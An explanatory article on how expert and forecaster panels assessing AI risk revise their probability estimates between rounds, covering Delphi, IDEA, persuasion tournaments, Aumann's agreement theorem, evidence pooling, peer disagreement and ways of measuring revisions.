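# Do expert panels assessing AI risk update on each other?

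## How expert panels judge AI risk in rounds

An expert panel on AI risk is a group of people who give researchers numerical estimates of the harm that artificial intelligence may cause. Panelists usually know a great deal about AI, a field such as cybersecurity, or forecasting. They most often estimate a probability, such as the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 or that a criminal group with access to a given chatbot will write working malware. Some recent studies also use language models as panelists.

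Most of these panels answer the same questions more than once. A round is one set of answers from the whole panel. Between rounds, the organisers give feedback, which is information about what the other panelists answered and why. A revision is the difference between a panelist's answers to the same question in two rounds. Convergence means that the panel's answers are closer together in the later round than in the earlier one.

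### Why researchers turn to panels

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from its base rate, which is how often fires have happened in the past. The worst outcomes of AI have no base rate. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, point out that scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems are unprecedented by definition. AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons design resemble earlier threats, but the new technology makes the old record a poor guide. Early attempts to quantify these risks therefore have to rely on expert elicitation, the methodical collection of expert judgments, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

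AI developers have many measurements, but nearly all of them concern what a model can do. A high score on hacking exercises does not show how many companies will lose their data. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat such scores as indirect evidence and ask experts to estimate how much harm those capabilities could lead to. They acknowledge that the resulting risk models are hard to check because data on actual harm is scarce. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the estimate.

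There is also a more political reason to collect explicit numbers. Karger, an economist who has run large forecasting studies, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone states them. Policymakers who hold a hearing on AI risk assume that the risk is large enough to matter, yet the speakers rarely say what probability they are starting from.

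### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique for military purposes in the 1950s. Forecasters in other fields later adopted it, and a 1976 study used it to estimate what share of cars would be electric within ten years.

Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe the process in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. The organisers write questions and send them to experts, from a handful to more than a hundred. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then circulate the answers and reasons anonymously, in full or in summary. The experts reconsider, and the cycle repeats until they agree or their answers stop changing, typically after two to four rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a recent example with 272 experts and three rounds.

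The anonymity is meant to keep rank and force of personality out of the exchange. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) note in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that when experts must reach agreement in a room, a few vocal people can dominate and others may defer to their seniors. In the probabilistic form of Delphi they describe, each expert gives a range of values for an unknown quantity, or a single probability for a one-off event. After the last round, the organisers usually average the results with equal weights.

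The Delphi method assumes that experts' answers will converge over the rounds as they read one another's rationales, an expectation Wilson and colleagues state explicitly. This requires experts to read the rationales, and the rationales to still convey the experts' reasons after being anonymized and perhaps condensed. Panels usually stop when answers stop changing, but that doesn't show whether the experts have absorbed every argument or lost interest.

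According to Koessler and Schuett, Delphi usually beats both the average of separate judgments and unstructured group discussion at estimating known quantities and making near-term forecasts. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which participants made 30-year forecasts about the mental health profession in the United States and were right about whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. Neither result applies easily to AI catastrophe, since expert forecasting is especially hard for events without precedent.

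### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a modified Delphi with a conversation in the middle. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions on biosecurity, and its developers later refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, give the full procedure:

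1. **Investigate.** Each panelist studies the question and answers privately. For a quantity, the panelist gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first so that people think about extreme cases before they fix on a favourite number.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers show everyone's estimates on a graph, under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low, and the panelists compare evidence and sort out what the question means.
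3. **Estimate.** Each panelist answers again, privately.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers mathematically, often by taking the mean.

Panelists differ in how confident they are in their own intervals, so the organisers rescale the intervals before showing them. Suppose a panelist's best guess is 30, the lower bound is 20, and the panelist is 50% confident in the interval. To get an 80% interval, the organisers multiply the distance of 10 between the best guess and the lower bound by 80/50, which moves the lower bound to 14.

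The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, not to produce consensus. This assumes that part of the spread in the first round comes from misunderstanding, or from evidence that only some panelists have seen, and that discussion can remove that part. The final estimates are then averaged, even if panelists still disagree.

An example in the guide shows how little a panel's average may reveal about its members. Experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a section of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or lower, so the median would have been no higher than 0.50, but the remaining guess was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, most experts kept their answers and only three revised them, but the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

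SaferAI, a research organisation that builds models of AI risk, has used the protocol on a very short timetable. In the pilot workshop that Murray and colleagues ran, cybersecurity experts looked at five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest exercise a language model could solve, then estimated the probability that criminals using that model would succeed in creating malware. They had seven and a half minutes to read and give a first answer, five minutes to see and discuss the other estimates, and two and a half minutes to give a final answer. The organisers learned in conversations after the workshop that two experts had misinterpreted the question, and excluded their responses. The discussion is meant to clear up that kind of confusion, so five minutes was evidently too short.

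The organisation's later procedure allows far more time, up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. It also brings in superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, to probe the experts' reasoning. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this procedure to a panel on cyber risk. Murray and colleagues write in their description of the method that the experts need not reach consensus or even change their initial estimates.

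### The forecasting tournament with persuasion

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people compete to give the most accurate probabilities, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A persuasion tournament also rewards people for explaining their reasoning well. The best-known example on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with superforecasters and subject experts.

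Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that forecasters gave their own probabilities and written rationales, then refined both in teams over four stages. Each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made. Prizes went to good rationales, especially those that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave forecasters a reason to share strong arguments, which they might benefit from keeping to themselves in an ordinary contest.

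Scoring is the tournament's weak point. *Improving judgments of existential risk* warns that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, and the answers may then come too late. For questions beyond 2030, the tournament instead used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the two groups best scored highest. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at short-range forecasting, but it is unclear whether the link holds over decades. The rule also rewards forecasters for learning about each other, and they can become much better at predicting what the experts will say without finding any of it convincing.

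According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind the format was that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would let the two groups converge on good predictions. This is the most demanding of the four procedures because forecasters have to recognise a better argument and move towards it, even on questions whose answers will not be known in time to correct them.

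### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, the organisers recruit two camps that disagree, record where each one stands, and have them examine each other's case. The participants then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view or narrow the gap between the camps. At the end they answer the original question again. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, between people worried about an AI catastrophe and people sceptical of it.

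The format comes from science, where rivals can usually run an experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from one such project on theories of consciousness, explains that the experiments are meant to distinguish among theories, so each theory should make a prediction for each test. But a theory that does not bear directly on a test needs extra assumptions to make a prediction, and the search for a test that suits every theory can end in one that is peripheral to all of them. The two camps on AI risk cannot run an experiment on human extinction, so they look for a crux that events will settle within a few years. They face much the same problem, because a question that both sides can forecast and that resolves soon may not matter much to either.

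The institute's stated purpose was to understand what drives the disagreement, so a collaboration can succeed even if nobody changes their estimate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and around 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One respondent rejected the question, saying that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

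### How much evidence should move a belief

Judging a revision requires some standard for how far a given piece of evidence ought to move someone. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. If a hypothesis has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then says:

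odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model can break into a company's network without human help. This is the panelist's prior. The panelist then learns that the model has passed a difficult hacking test. The panelist thinks a model with the ability would pass 80% of the time and a model without it would pass 20% of the time, perhaps because it had seen the solutions in training. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

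Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a 10% probability are ln(1/9), about −2.20. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds ln 4, about 1.39, which gives −0.81, or 31% again. The evidence adds 1.39 to everyone's log-odds, whatever probability they start from. It would move one panelist from 1% to about 4%, and another from 50% to 80%. The second panelist moves about ten times as far in percentage points, although both give the evidence equal weight.

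Independent pieces of evidence also add up on this scale. A second independent test result of the same strength would take the panelist in the example from 31% to 64%. But if another panelist only passes on the result that the first has already read, the evidence is shared and the estimate should stay at 31%.

In a real panel, evidence rarely comes with a likelihood ratio, and often it is another person's estimate. Wilson and colleagues develop a method for such cases in which a decision maker treats the experts' answers as data and applies Bayes' rule to them. The difficult part is working out how probable those answers would be in each possible state of the world. Experts' judgments are often strongly correlated, and formal procedures add to the correlation by giving everyone the same background material.

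It can be hard to tell how another person's estimate has affected even one expert. To check their review process, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve estimates, three of which they had falsified, and warned that some might be false. The expert objected to all three false estimates. For one step of an attack, the team had replaced its own central estimate of 50% with 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. The expert may have reached that figure independently, or the false estimate may have raised it. We can't tell which without an estimate the expert made before seeing the false one.

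Panels that work in rounds record each panelist's earlier answer, so a revision is visible, but its cause is not. An unchanged answer is no easier to interpret. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the persuasion tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. What does a changed or unchanged answer show about whether panelists learned from each other?

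## How far a panelist should move

Suppose a panelist answers 10%, reads the other panelists' answers, and then changes to 12%. That revision may be too small, too large or right, depending on what the others knew that this panelist didn't. The warranted update is the revision that the information in the feedback justifies, given what the panelist already knew. Judging whether a panelist is stubborn requires at least a rough estimate of the warranted update.

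The best-known standard is very demanding. It comes from a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, two people with different evidence cannot knowingly go on disagreeing.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered what happens when two people learn each other's posteriors. A posterior is the probability someone gives to an event after taking their evidence into account. Aumann proved that the two posteriors must be equal if the following premises hold:

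1. The two people have a common prior. Before either of them saw any private evidence, they gave the same probability to everything.
2. Their posteriors are common knowledge. Both know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.
3. Each knows what evidence the other could have received, though not what the other actually received.
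4. Both revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and each knows that the other does.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is 30% and Ben's is 20%. Then in every situation consistent with their common knowledge, Ann's evidence would lead her to 30%. The average over all those situations is also 30%, so this is the probability of the event given only their common knowledge. The same argument for Ben makes that probability 20%. But Ann and Ben share a prior, which gives only one probability for the event in those situations, so their posteriors can't differ.

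Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely cases, numbered 1 to 4, in which the hypothesis is true in cases 1 and 4. Ann's evidence shows only whether the case is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. Ben's evidence shows only whether it is case 4. The true case is 1, so Ann is left with cases 1 and 2 and gives the hypothesis a 50% chance, while Ben is left with cases 1, 2 and 3 and gives it 33%. Each can work out the other's probability from their own evidence. But the probabilities are not common knowledge, because Ben can't rule out case 3, and in case 3 Ann would not know whether Ben was at 33% or 100%.

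### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two people can reach common knowledge of their posteriors. Each person announces a posterior, revises it after hearing the other's, and announces it again. If they have a common prior and there are finitely many things each could have learned, they will agree after a finite number of rounds.

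We can run Aumann's example as a panel in which Ann and Ben answer at the same time and then see each other's answers. In the first round, Ann says 50% and Ben says 33%. Ben's answer rules out case 4, which Ann had already ruled out, so she says 50% again in the second round. Ben repeats 33%, because Ann's first answer would have been 50% in any of the four cases. But in case 3, Ann would have dropped to 0% in the second round, after learning that it wasn't case 4. Since she stayed at 50%, Ben can rule out case 3, and he moves to 50% in the third round.

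An organiser who ended the panel when answers stopped changing would have stopped after the second round. The two people would still have disagreed and would have appeared to ignore each other, although both were reasoning perfectly. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that for any number of rounds, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting answers until the last round and then agree.

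Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite series of answers could be the start of a rational exchange, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people take turns answering 25% and then both jump to 75%. In another, an expert who already has all the relevant information rightly answers 75% every time, while the other person stays at 25% for a while before agreeing.

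So nobody can show from a few answers alone that a panelist updated irrationally. Showing this requires some knowledge of the panelists' evidence, or enough revisions to test statistically.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997), a survey of this literature, describes two scientists considering seven possible laws of nature. Both start by giving a 75% probability to a proposition that is false. They then run different experiments, which move the first scientist to 86% and the second to 71%. After they tell each other their probabilities, the first moves to 78% and the second to 88%, and after another exchange they agree on 78%. Neither makes a mistake, but both end up slightly further from the truth than they were before the experiments.

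Two people can also agree without sharing what they know. In an example from LessWrong's review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. Both say one in six, whatever they rolled, so neither has a reason to revise. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether the numbers matched.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in theory. If the dice are slightly uneven, for example, each person's probability depends on the number they rolled, so announcing the probability reveals the number. In the review's version, the probabilities range from 16.4% to 17.0%, so this works only if people report them very precisely. A panelist who rounds to the nearest 5% would report the same probability for every roll.

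### How real panels depart from the premises

How far a panelist should move depends largely on whether the panelists share a common prior. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that disagreement is easy to justify between people whose priors differ and very hard to justify otherwise. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he didn't consider this evidence conclusive, because they may also suspect each other of systematic errors.

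Aumann also applied this to the Delphi method. He thought it made sense to reconcile experts' probabilities if the experts were implicitly exchanging information, but not if they had started with different priors. Different priors seem likely on a question such as human extinction from AI, which has no base rate. Suppose one panelist starts at 1% and another at 20%, and both then accept a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The first should move to about 4% and the second to 50%. Both would have updated fully, but the gap between them would have grown from 19 percentage points to about 46.

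Common knowledge is also hard to achieve. A Delphi panel comes close in its early rounds, because everyone receives the same summary. But in most panels, the panelists never see each other's final estimates, so the theorem doesn't require those estimates to agree.

The type of feedback matters too. Bonanno and Nehring report that the theorem still holds if people learn only certain totals or averages of everyone's probabilities, which include the mean but not the median. They also describe a result showing that a group of three or more may never agree if its members message each other privately, even if the messages follow a reasonable pattern. A tournament that divides people into teams could have the same problem.

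The theorem's agents also treat an answer as a clue to what the other person has seen. Geanakoplos (2021) compares them to Sherlock Holmes and suggests that most people are more like Dr. Watson, taking signals at face value, overlooking what didn't happen, and sometimes ignoring unpleasant information. To move in the third round, Ben had to notice that Ann had *not* changed her answer and work out why. Few panelists will do that with forty anonymous estimates on a graph.

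Finally, panelists often don't know what kind of evidence the others might have. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Someone who sees one toss land heads should give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so should someone who sees three heads and one tail. Suppose Ann says 2/3 after four tosses and hears Ben say 1/3. Ben could have reached 1/3 by seeing a single tail, or by seeing one head and three tails. Ann should move to 4/7, or about 57%, in the first case and to 50% in the second.

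### Three panelists at 31%

In the coin example, Ann and Ben know they watched different tosses. Panelists on AI risk often read the same papers, so they also have to work out how much of their evidence overlaps.

Suppose three panelists all start at 10% on the earlier question of whether a new AI model can break into a company's network. Each has one finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour, so each reports 31%. The organisers show everyone the three answers.

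If the findings come from three independent tests, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. This gives odds of 64 to 9, so every panelist should move to about 88%. If all three panelists read the same study, they share one finding, which should be counted only once. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so every panelist should stay at 31%.

In both cases, the three panelists agree before and after the feedback, so a measure of their disagreement would be zero throughout. If they stay at 31%, they may have interpreted each other's estimates correctly or missed most of the available evidence.

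The panelists' evidence may also overlap only partly. If two panelists read one study and the third read another, they should all move to 64%. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for experts whose signals are all equally correlated. The rule adds up their log-likelihood ratios and multiplies the sum by 1/(1 + (t − 1)ρ), where t is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation. With three panelists and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the sum, so the combined likelihood ratio falls from 64 to 8 and the panelists should move to 47%. A modest change in what they assume about each other's sources can therefore matter more than the findings themselves.

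Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, show how badly experts can update when they know nothing about each other's information. In their example, a true hypothesis has two rivals, A and B, and all three start out equally likely. One expert has ruled out A and another has ruled out B, so together they could prove the hypothesis. Each reports 50%. The organisers publish the answers and ask again. If the experts all believe the two have ruled out different rivals, they will say 100%. If they wrongly believe both are relying on the same source, they will stay at 50%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they will settle on about 69%.

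A better formula for combining forecasts wouldn't make up for not knowing how the experts' evidence overlaps. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies rules that combine two experts' probabilities into one. It measures how much larger each rule's squared error can be, in the worst case, than that of an ideal observer who sees all the evidence and knows how it overlaps. If the evidence can overlap in any way, no rule can guarantee a gap smaller than 0.25, and a rule that ignores both experts and always answers 50% does equally well. When the experts' signals are independent of each other given the true state, a simple formula reduces the worst-case gap to about 0.026. Most panels are presumably far from the worst case, but the answers alone don't show organisers how far.

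*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking experts to predict each other's answers. In the paper's example, each expert has a private signal and they all see a common one. An expert's prediction of a colleague's answer reveals the common signal, because that is all the expert knows about the colleague's information. One such prediction is enough to separate the private signals from the common one and combine them perfectly.

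The same idea would work for the three panelists at 31%. Before they see any feedback, the organisers could ask one of them to predict another's forecast. If the panelist knows that all three read the same study, they will predict 31%. If the panelist knows that they ran separate tests, they have to allow for the possibility that the model failed the other panelist's test. With the pass rates from the earlier example, 80% for a capable model and 20% for an incapable one, they should expect the other's forecast to be about 13.5% on average.

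The more obvious solution is to ask experts for their reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues model an expert's belief as a sum of separate pieces of information, some of which other experts also have. Reading the rationale as well as the belief lets a panelist see those pieces and set aside the ones they already had. This is a good argument for circulating rationales in a Delphi panel, provided they name the evidence. If a rationale says only that "current models are improving quickly", other panelists can't tell whether it rests on evidence they already have.

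Writing a proper rationale also takes effort, and experts have little reason to write one if a number alone has the same influence. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore suggest that whoever combines the answers should commit in advance to ignoring any without a rationale.

An experiment cited by Osipov and Osipov gives some support for sharing evidence directly. Participants used a prediction market to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. When they kept their evidence private and could learn from others only through market prices, the market failed to combine the information in half of the cases. When all the evidence was public, the final price matched the correct probability every time.

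### Averaging and Bayesian pooling

A panelist who can't work out what the others know might move towards their average. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a formal version of this in 1974. Each person gives every member of the group, including themselves, a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, their new estimate is the weighted average of everyone's previous estimates.

Suppose Ann starts at 10% and Ben at 50%. Ann gives Ben's estimate a weight of 0.2, and Ben gives Ann's a weight of 0.4. After one round they are at 18% and 34%. The gap shrinks by 60% every round, and they eventually settle at about 23%. Delphi organisers hope to see this kind of convergence, but it doesn't require either person to know anything about the other's evidence, and it would happen just as smoothly if both had made up their first answers.

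Averaging also can't take anyone beyond the range of the original estimates. Three panelists who all say 31% will stay at 31% whatever weights they use, which is right only if their evidence is fully shared. Bayesian pooling, by contrast, tries to combine the evidence behind the estimates. If the evidence is independent and everyone started from the same prior, the rule is:

pooled log-odds = prior log-odds + the sum of each panelist's change in log-odds

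For the three panelists, this is −2.20 + 3 × 1.39, or about 1.96, which is the log-odds of 88%. The rule can also move someone past everyone else's estimate, which an organiser might mistake for an overreaction. For example, the scientist went from 71% to 88% after hearing 86%.

Frongillo and colleagues note that averaging probabilities tends to suit redundant information, while averaging on a logarithmic scale tends to suit independent sources. But even a logarithmic average leaves three answers of 31% at 31%. To move beyond the average, forecasters "extremize", pushing the combined probability away from the middle or from the prior. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that plain averages are underconfident when experts draw on diverse sources. But if the experts all read the same study, extremizing will count it several times.

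Bayesian methods can allow for overlap by grouping experts. Wilson and colleagues treat answers within a group as more strongly correlated than answers from different groups, and suggest using Delphi rationales to form the groups. They tested their method on a study of erosion in dams, in which 11 experts had answered 11 questions with known answers. They had no rationales, so they grouped the experts by profession. They scored the forecasts with a logarithmic rule, where higher is better. The best expert scored −2.78, an equal-weight average scored −1.70, and the Bayesian method scored −0.68.

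That is a large improvement, although it may not come mainly from handling shared evidence. All the experts gave ranges that were too narrow, and the Bayesian method produced much wider ones. The questions were also about measurable quantities. There is no similar set of answers to test the method against for a one-off event such as an AI catastrophe.

### Disagreement between peers

If panelists have shared all their evidence and still disagree, the disagreement itself suggests that at least one of them has made a mistake. Philosophers have debated since the 2000s how much weight a person should then give to the opinion of an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it.

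On the conciliatory view, you should move substantially towards a peer who disagrees with you. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, notes that people often respond imperfectly to their evidence, and treats disagreement as an opportunity to correct for this. In his best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic separately work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other is more likely to have made a mistake, so both should become much less confident in their own answers.

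*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. Its main argument is that favouring your own conclusion leads to an absurd result. Suppose you and a peer disagree a hundred times, and you favour your own answer each time. You could then conclude that your peer had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, without having checked any of the answers. Your only evidence would be that you disagreed.

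Elga's argument applies only to peers. He also describes advisers you should treat as gurus, which means believing what you expect they would believe if they also had your extra evidence. A forecaster with no technical background might reasonably treat a malware specialist as a guru on malware, but as a peer on how quickly criminals will adopt new tools.

The main objection to the equal weight view, from Kelly's *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010), is that it ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose two panelists read the same test report, which supports a probability of 10%. One says 10%, but the other misreads a table and says 50%. According to the equal weight view, both should now say 30%, so the panelist who read the report correctly has to move as far as the one who didn't. If both had misread the table and said 50%, the view would give them no reason to change their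 minds, and an unreasonable belief would become reasonable just because two people held it.

Kelly's alternative is the Total Evidence View, on which the right response depends on both the original evidence and what your peers think of it. It is a moderate form of the steadfast view, which holds that people may sometimes keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. Kelly's best argument is that one of the two panelists responded correctly to the report, and the other's mistake doesn't cancel that.

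Both panelists believe they read the table correctly. If a correct reading entitles a panelist to stand firm, both will feel entitled to, and the one who misread it won't move. A steadfast panelist could also use the original argument to dismiss any number of experts who reject it. Conciliationists therefore want people to judge a peer's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out a problem with the conciliatory view. Many capable philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends conciliation while acknowledging that another philosopher has already declared the view dead.

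In a later argument, from the 3:16 AM interview *Disagreement*, Christensen imagines two equally educated meteorologists with the same data, one confident that it will rain tomorrow and the other confident that it won't. Even if the data allow more than one rational interpretation, one of the meteorologists will be wrong about the rain, and each has a reason to doubt their own reliability. If this is right, panelists assessing AI risk can't defend an unchanged estimate just by saying that they started from a different but equally rational prior.

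It is less clear how far panelists should move. On the equal weight view, two peers should meet halfway, but the halfway point between 1% and 50% is about 25% if you average the probabilities and 9% if you average the log-odds. Panelists also have to decide whether they are peers. The friends in the restaurant have compared answers many times and can check them with a calculator. Panelists who disagree about human extinction have no such record, and would find it hard to judge each other's reliability without going back to the arguments they disagree about.

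## Measuring change between rounds

Organisers can measure how much panelists changed their answers between rounds, though they can rarely calculate how much they should have changed them. The many ways of measuring change can give contradictory results. *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) reviewed six decades of Delphi research and found 15 types of measure for consensus, stability or both, as well as studies that had used statistical tests incorrectly.

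A hypothetical panel shows what the common measures of change capture. Five panelists estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The organisers show them the panel's median, 5%, and ask again.

| Panelist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Revision in percentage points | Revision in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.1% | 0.5% | +0.4 | +1.61 |
| Dev | 1% | 2% | +1 | +0.70 |
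| Eva | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Finn | 20% | 15% | −5 | −0.35 |
| Gus | 40% | 30% | −10 | −0.44 |

### How far the answers moved

The simplest measure is the share of panelists who revise:

share who revise = panelists who changed their answer / panelists who answered in both rounds

Here the share of answers changed after the feedback is 4/5, or 80%. A tiny change counts as much as a complete reversal, and the direction doesn't matter. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* reports on two online panels in which 55 people answered up to 38 questions twice. They changed 47% of their answers, with 28% of all answers moving towards the group's median and 19% moving away from it.

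The mean absolute revision takes size into account:

mean absolute revision = average of |second answer − first answer|

The five panelists' average absolute change between rounds is 3.28 percentage points. Without absolute values, upward and downward revisions would partly cancel out, and the average would be −2.72.

The change in the median is the second round's median minus the first round's. It shows whether the panel's headline forecast has moved. Here it is zero, because Eva gives the same answer in both rounds and every other panelist stays on the same side of her. The medians alone don't show that the other four panelists changed their answers.

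### Percentage points or log-odds

Gus updated most in percentage points, moving 25 times as far as Cara. But Cara updated most in log-odds, with a revision of 1.61, more than three times Gus's 0.44. Cara moved as if she had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of a catastrophe, compared with a ratio of only about 1.6 against it for Gus.

If organisers ignore small changes, the scale also affects the share of panelists who count as having revised. Gus is the only one who counts if the minimum is 10 percentage points. If a revision must at least double or halve the odds, Cara and Dev count and Gus doesn't.

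Whether this panel became less worried, more worried or neither depends on which average you use. The mean probability fell from 13.2% to 10.5%, but if you average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability, it rose from 3.7% to 5.0%.

Log-odds are usually better for studying learning, because equally strong evidence should produce equal revisions on that scale. Percentage points are often better for making decisions. If the loss from a catastrophe is fixed, Gus's revision reduces the expected loss far more than Cara's increases it.

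Log-odds have a practical weakness, though. People may not distinguish carefully between 0.1% and 0.5%, and Cara may just have chosen a different way to write "very unlikely". A first answer of 0% is a worse problem because its log-odds are minus infinity. Researchers have to replace it with a small positive number, and their choice can dominate the result. If Cara had started at 0%, replacing it with 0.1% would give a revision of 1.61, while replacing it with 0.01% would give 3.92.

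When estimates range over several orders of magnitude, a few enormous guesses can dominate the average revision on the ordinary scale, just as one guess dominated the average in the starfish example. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) discusses an experiment in which most guesses were low and a few were extremely high. Averaging the logarithms of the guesses gave a result closer to the truth than individuals' first estimates in 77.1% of cases.

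### Spread, and the gap between camps

The interquartile range is the distance between the first and third quartiles, which contain the middle half of the answers. The standard deviation uses every answer:

standard deviation = √(sum of squared distances from the mean / (n − 1))

With five panelists, the quartiles are usually the second-lowest and fourth-lowest answers, so the interquartile range falls from 19 points (1% to 20%) to 13 points (2% to 15%), or by 32%. The standard deviation falls from 17.0 to 12.3 points, or by 28%. In log-odds, both measures fall by about a third, so the panel's answers converged whether measured in percentage points or log-odds.

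The two measures can easily move in opposite directions. If Gus had gone up to 90% instead of down to 30%, the interquartile range would still have fallen to 13 points, but the standard deviation would have more than doubled. The interquartile range is useful for ignoring an eccentric answer, but on AI risk the extreme answers may be what the organisers most want to understand.

When a panel has two camps, organisers can measure how much of the disagreement has gone:

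share of the gap closed = 1 − (gap in the later round / gap in the first round)

Suppose Cara and Dev are the sceptics, Finn and Gus are the worried camp, and Eva belongs to neither. The sceptics' mean answer rises from 0.55% to 1.25%, and the worried camp's falls from 30% to 22.5%. The gap shrinks from 29.45 percentage points to 21.25, so 28% of it has closed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues use the same kind of measure in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* for the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. In that study, a crux was expected to close about 1 of the roughly 20 percentage points between the camps, or 5%.

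Measured in percentage points, the worried camp made 91% of the movement that narrowed the gap. Measured in log-odds, the gap narrowed by 32%, and the sceptics made three-quarters of the movement. Each camp could therefore cite a standard calculation as evidence that it was more open-minded than the other.

### Weight on advice

None of these measures compares a panelist's revision with the feedback that prompted it. Psychologists who study advice do this with a ratio:

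weight on advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway toward it, and 1 means they adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets that used this ratio or a variant. Average weights ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how good the advice seemed.

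Taking the median of 5% as the advice, the five panelists have these weights:

| Panelist | Weight in percentage points | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Dev | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Eva | undefined | undefined |
| Finn | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Gus | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The scale matters here too. In percentage points, Cara almost ignored the panel, while in log-odds she gave it about twice as much weight as Finn or Gus did.

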